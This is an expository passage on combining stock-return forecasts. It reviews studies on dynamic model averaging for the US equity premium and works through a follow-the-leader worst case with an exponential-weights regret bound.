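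Each of 26 models forecast monthly excess returns on the S&P 500 up to 2015 from a single predictor. Twelve predictors were economic variables and fourteen were technical indicators, such as whether the index stood above its recent average. The coefficients could drift over time. The table gives the out-of-sample R² against the historical mean for three starting dates. The rows for dynamic averaging use the slowest-drifting coefficients tested.

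| Weights | From 1960 | From 1976 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.44% | 0.88% | 0.67% |
| Bayesian, $\alpha=1$ | −1.26% | −2.23% | −0.15% |
| Dynamic, $\alpha=0.99$ | −0.54% | −1.13% | −1.47% |
| Dynamic, $\alpha=0.95$ | −6.32% | −5.89% | −6.94% |
| Dynamic, $\alpha=0.90$ | −11.71% | −10.00% | −11.48% |
| Mixture of several values of $\alpha$ | 1.72% | 0.91% | 0.88% |

Equal weights beat every version that used a single value of $\alpha$. The very poor results for $\alpha=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.90$ are hard to reconcile with the formula. With $\alpha=0.90$, the weights depend mainly on about the last ten months, which is too little evidence to move them far from equal, so the R² should be close to that of equal weights. Something else in the calculation may explain the poor results, which makes these rows weak evidence against a short memory.

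Byrne and Fu's method, in the last row, averages over several values of $\alpha$, including zero, their setting for equal weights. Its lead over equal weights is at most 0.28 points. They chose the range after finding in experiments that lower values gave worse results, so the method benefits somewhat from hindsight. For a cautious investor who pays 0.5% per trade, equal weights were slightly better from 1960 and from 1976, and their method was slightly better from 1988.

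Dangl and Halling (2011) report better results for Bayesian weights in *Predictive Regressions with Time-Varying Coefficients*. They used monthly data from 1937 to 2002 and averaged models with every combination of 13 predictors and with coefficients that were fixed or drifted at one of several speeds. With three speeds, counting zero for fixed coefficients, there are about 49,000 models. The coefficients can change over time, but the weights count every past month equally, as in ordinary Bayesian averaging.

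Their average forecast significantly outperformed the historical mean in all four evaluation periods, and an investor using it would have gained the equivalent of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points a year. When they allowed only fixed coefficients, the average significantly outperformed the historical mean in one of the four periods. They measured significance with Clark and West's adjusted test, which can favor a forecast even when its unadjusted MSE is higher than the historical mean's.

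The gain may come more from the drifting coefficients than from the averaging. Dangl and Halling also took the single model with the highest weight just before each evaluation period and kept it throughout, updating only its coefficients. When they allowed coefficients to drift, the chosen model also consistently beat the historical mean.

Another reservation is that data for the most important predictor, the relative valuation of stocks that respond strongly and weakly to the market, end in 2002. Dangl and Halling extended the sample to 2008 by letting predictors enter and leave, and their main results held. Byrne and Fu omitted the valuation predictor and used only one predictor per model, so the two studies differ in more than the periods they cover.

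Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo (2015), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice under Decision-Based Model Combinations*, object that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the models is true and rewards statistical fit when an investor cares about profit. As the record grows, Bayesian averaging also tends to put all the weight on one model. They instead base each model's weight on the certainty-equivalent return it would have earned, with recent months counting more. For an investor with a risk aversion of five, their combination earned a certainty-equivalent return almost one percentage point a year higher than any rival combination. This addresses the mismatch between squared error and profit, but it makes the weights depend on a particular investor's attitude to risk.

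### The worst case for following the leader

Theorists of sequential prediction call the switching rule with an expanding record "follow the leader". They study how badly it can do when the future may not resemble the past. In the constructed sequence below, candidate A always forecasts −1% and candidate B always forecasts 1%. The forecaster has no record in the first month, so she starts with A.

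| Month | Return | Total squared error so far, A | Total squared error so far, B | Choice | Squared error, rule | Squared error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | B | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.25 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 6.25 | 4.25 | B | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.25 | 8.25 | A | 4 | 1 |

The rule picks the wrong candidate every month for as long as the returns alternate. After 101 months its squared errors add up to 402, compared with about 200 for B, the better candidate, and 100 for the average of the two forecasts. No market would follow this pattern for long, but a milder version is possible if investors' trading removes each model's advantage soon after that model takes the lead.

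Exponential weights can't fail this badly. The measure of failure is called regret, which is the forecaster's total squared error minus that of the best single candidate in hindsight. Suppose no forecast ever misses by more than $M$. If the forecaster gives $N$ candidates equal weights at the start and then uses the exponential formula with $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=1/(2M^2)$, her weighted average $\hat f_t$ satisfies

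$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-\hat f_t)^2\;\le\;\min_j\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-f_{j,t})^2+2M^2\ln N$$

whatever the returns are. The proof is short. For this $\eta$, the function $\exp(-\eta(r-f)^2)$ is concave in $f$ over the allowed range, so its value at the weighted average forecast is at least the weighted average of its values at the candidates' forecasts. Multiplying these inequalities over all months gives

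$$\exp\!\Big(-\eta\sum_t(r_t-\hat f_t)^2\Big)\;\ge\;\frac1N\sum_j\exp\!\Big(-\eta\sum_t(r_t-f_{j,t})^2\Big)$$

The sum on the right is at least as large as its biggest term, which belongs to the best candidate. Taking logarithms and dividing by $-\eta$ gives the bound.

The extra term doesn't grow with time, so the average monthly regret shrinks toward zero or below. In the alternating sequence, where $M$ is 2, the method has a squared error of about 1.26 a month, less than either candidate's.

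For stock returns, though, the bound is too loose to help much. If monthly errors can reach 25 points and there are nine candidates, the extra term is about 2,750. Spread over Timmermann's 396 months, that is almost 7 a month, more than a quarter of a typical MSE of 25. Reducing it to 0.1 a month would take about 2,300 years of data. The required $\eta$ is also 25 times smaller than the Bayesian one. If one candidate's MSE over 396 months were lower than another's by 1% of the variance, it would still get only about 52% of their combined weight. A forecaster who wanted this guarantee would therefore end up close to an equal-weighted average.

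The bound is relative only to the best single candidate kept throughout. The forecaster may still fall behind when the best candidate changes, and her forecasts may be poor if all the candidates are poor.

### When all the candidates are poor

Recent research suggests that this last case matters for US stocks. *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts* (Denk and Löffler, 2024) found no evidence that combinations had predicted the US equity premium in recent decades. Methods that shrink the coefficients or condense many predictors into a few did no better. One important reason is that the errors of the individual forecasts have become more correlated. In the formula for two forecasts, averaging removes less error when $\rho$ is higher.

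Anshuman and Sharma (2025) found a similar result in *Predicting Equity Risk Premium*, using 14 standard predictors and monthly data. From 2005 to 2020, neither the average forecast nor any individual predictor outperformed the historical average.

They had more success by switching between predictors according to the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility derived from option prices. They compared the predictors' errors from May 1996 to December 2004, separately for months of normal and high uncertainty. The earnings-to-price ratio did best in normal months and inflation in uncertain ones. They then kept this pair for 2005 to 2020, and its forecasts beat the historical average significantly. The gain was worth around 4% a year to an investor.

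This resembles Zhu and Timmermann's dynamic rotation more than the switching rule, because current conditions decide which forecast to use. A strength of the design is that Anshuman and Sharma fixed the pair of predictors before the evaluation period. But they chose the pair from 14 predictors using 104 months of errors, and only some of those months were uncertain. The evaluation period also includes the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, so a few extreme months may account for much of the gain. They checked that the result holds under other ways of classifying the months, but that doesn't rule out a lucky choice of predictors.

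Averaging may still help if the candidates contain better information. In *The Aggregated Equity Risk Premium*, Azevedo (2026) averages neural networks of varying complexity that forecast individual stocks, then adds up the results to forecast the market. The inputs include company characteristics only after their publication, which avoids one kind of look-ahead bias. From 2000 to 2021 the out-of-sample R² was 2.74%, and trading gains remained after costs. If the forecasts are monthly, Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that an investor could more than triple her average excess return, a gain large enough to be a reason for caution. The result also doesn't separate the benefit of averaging from that of the company data.
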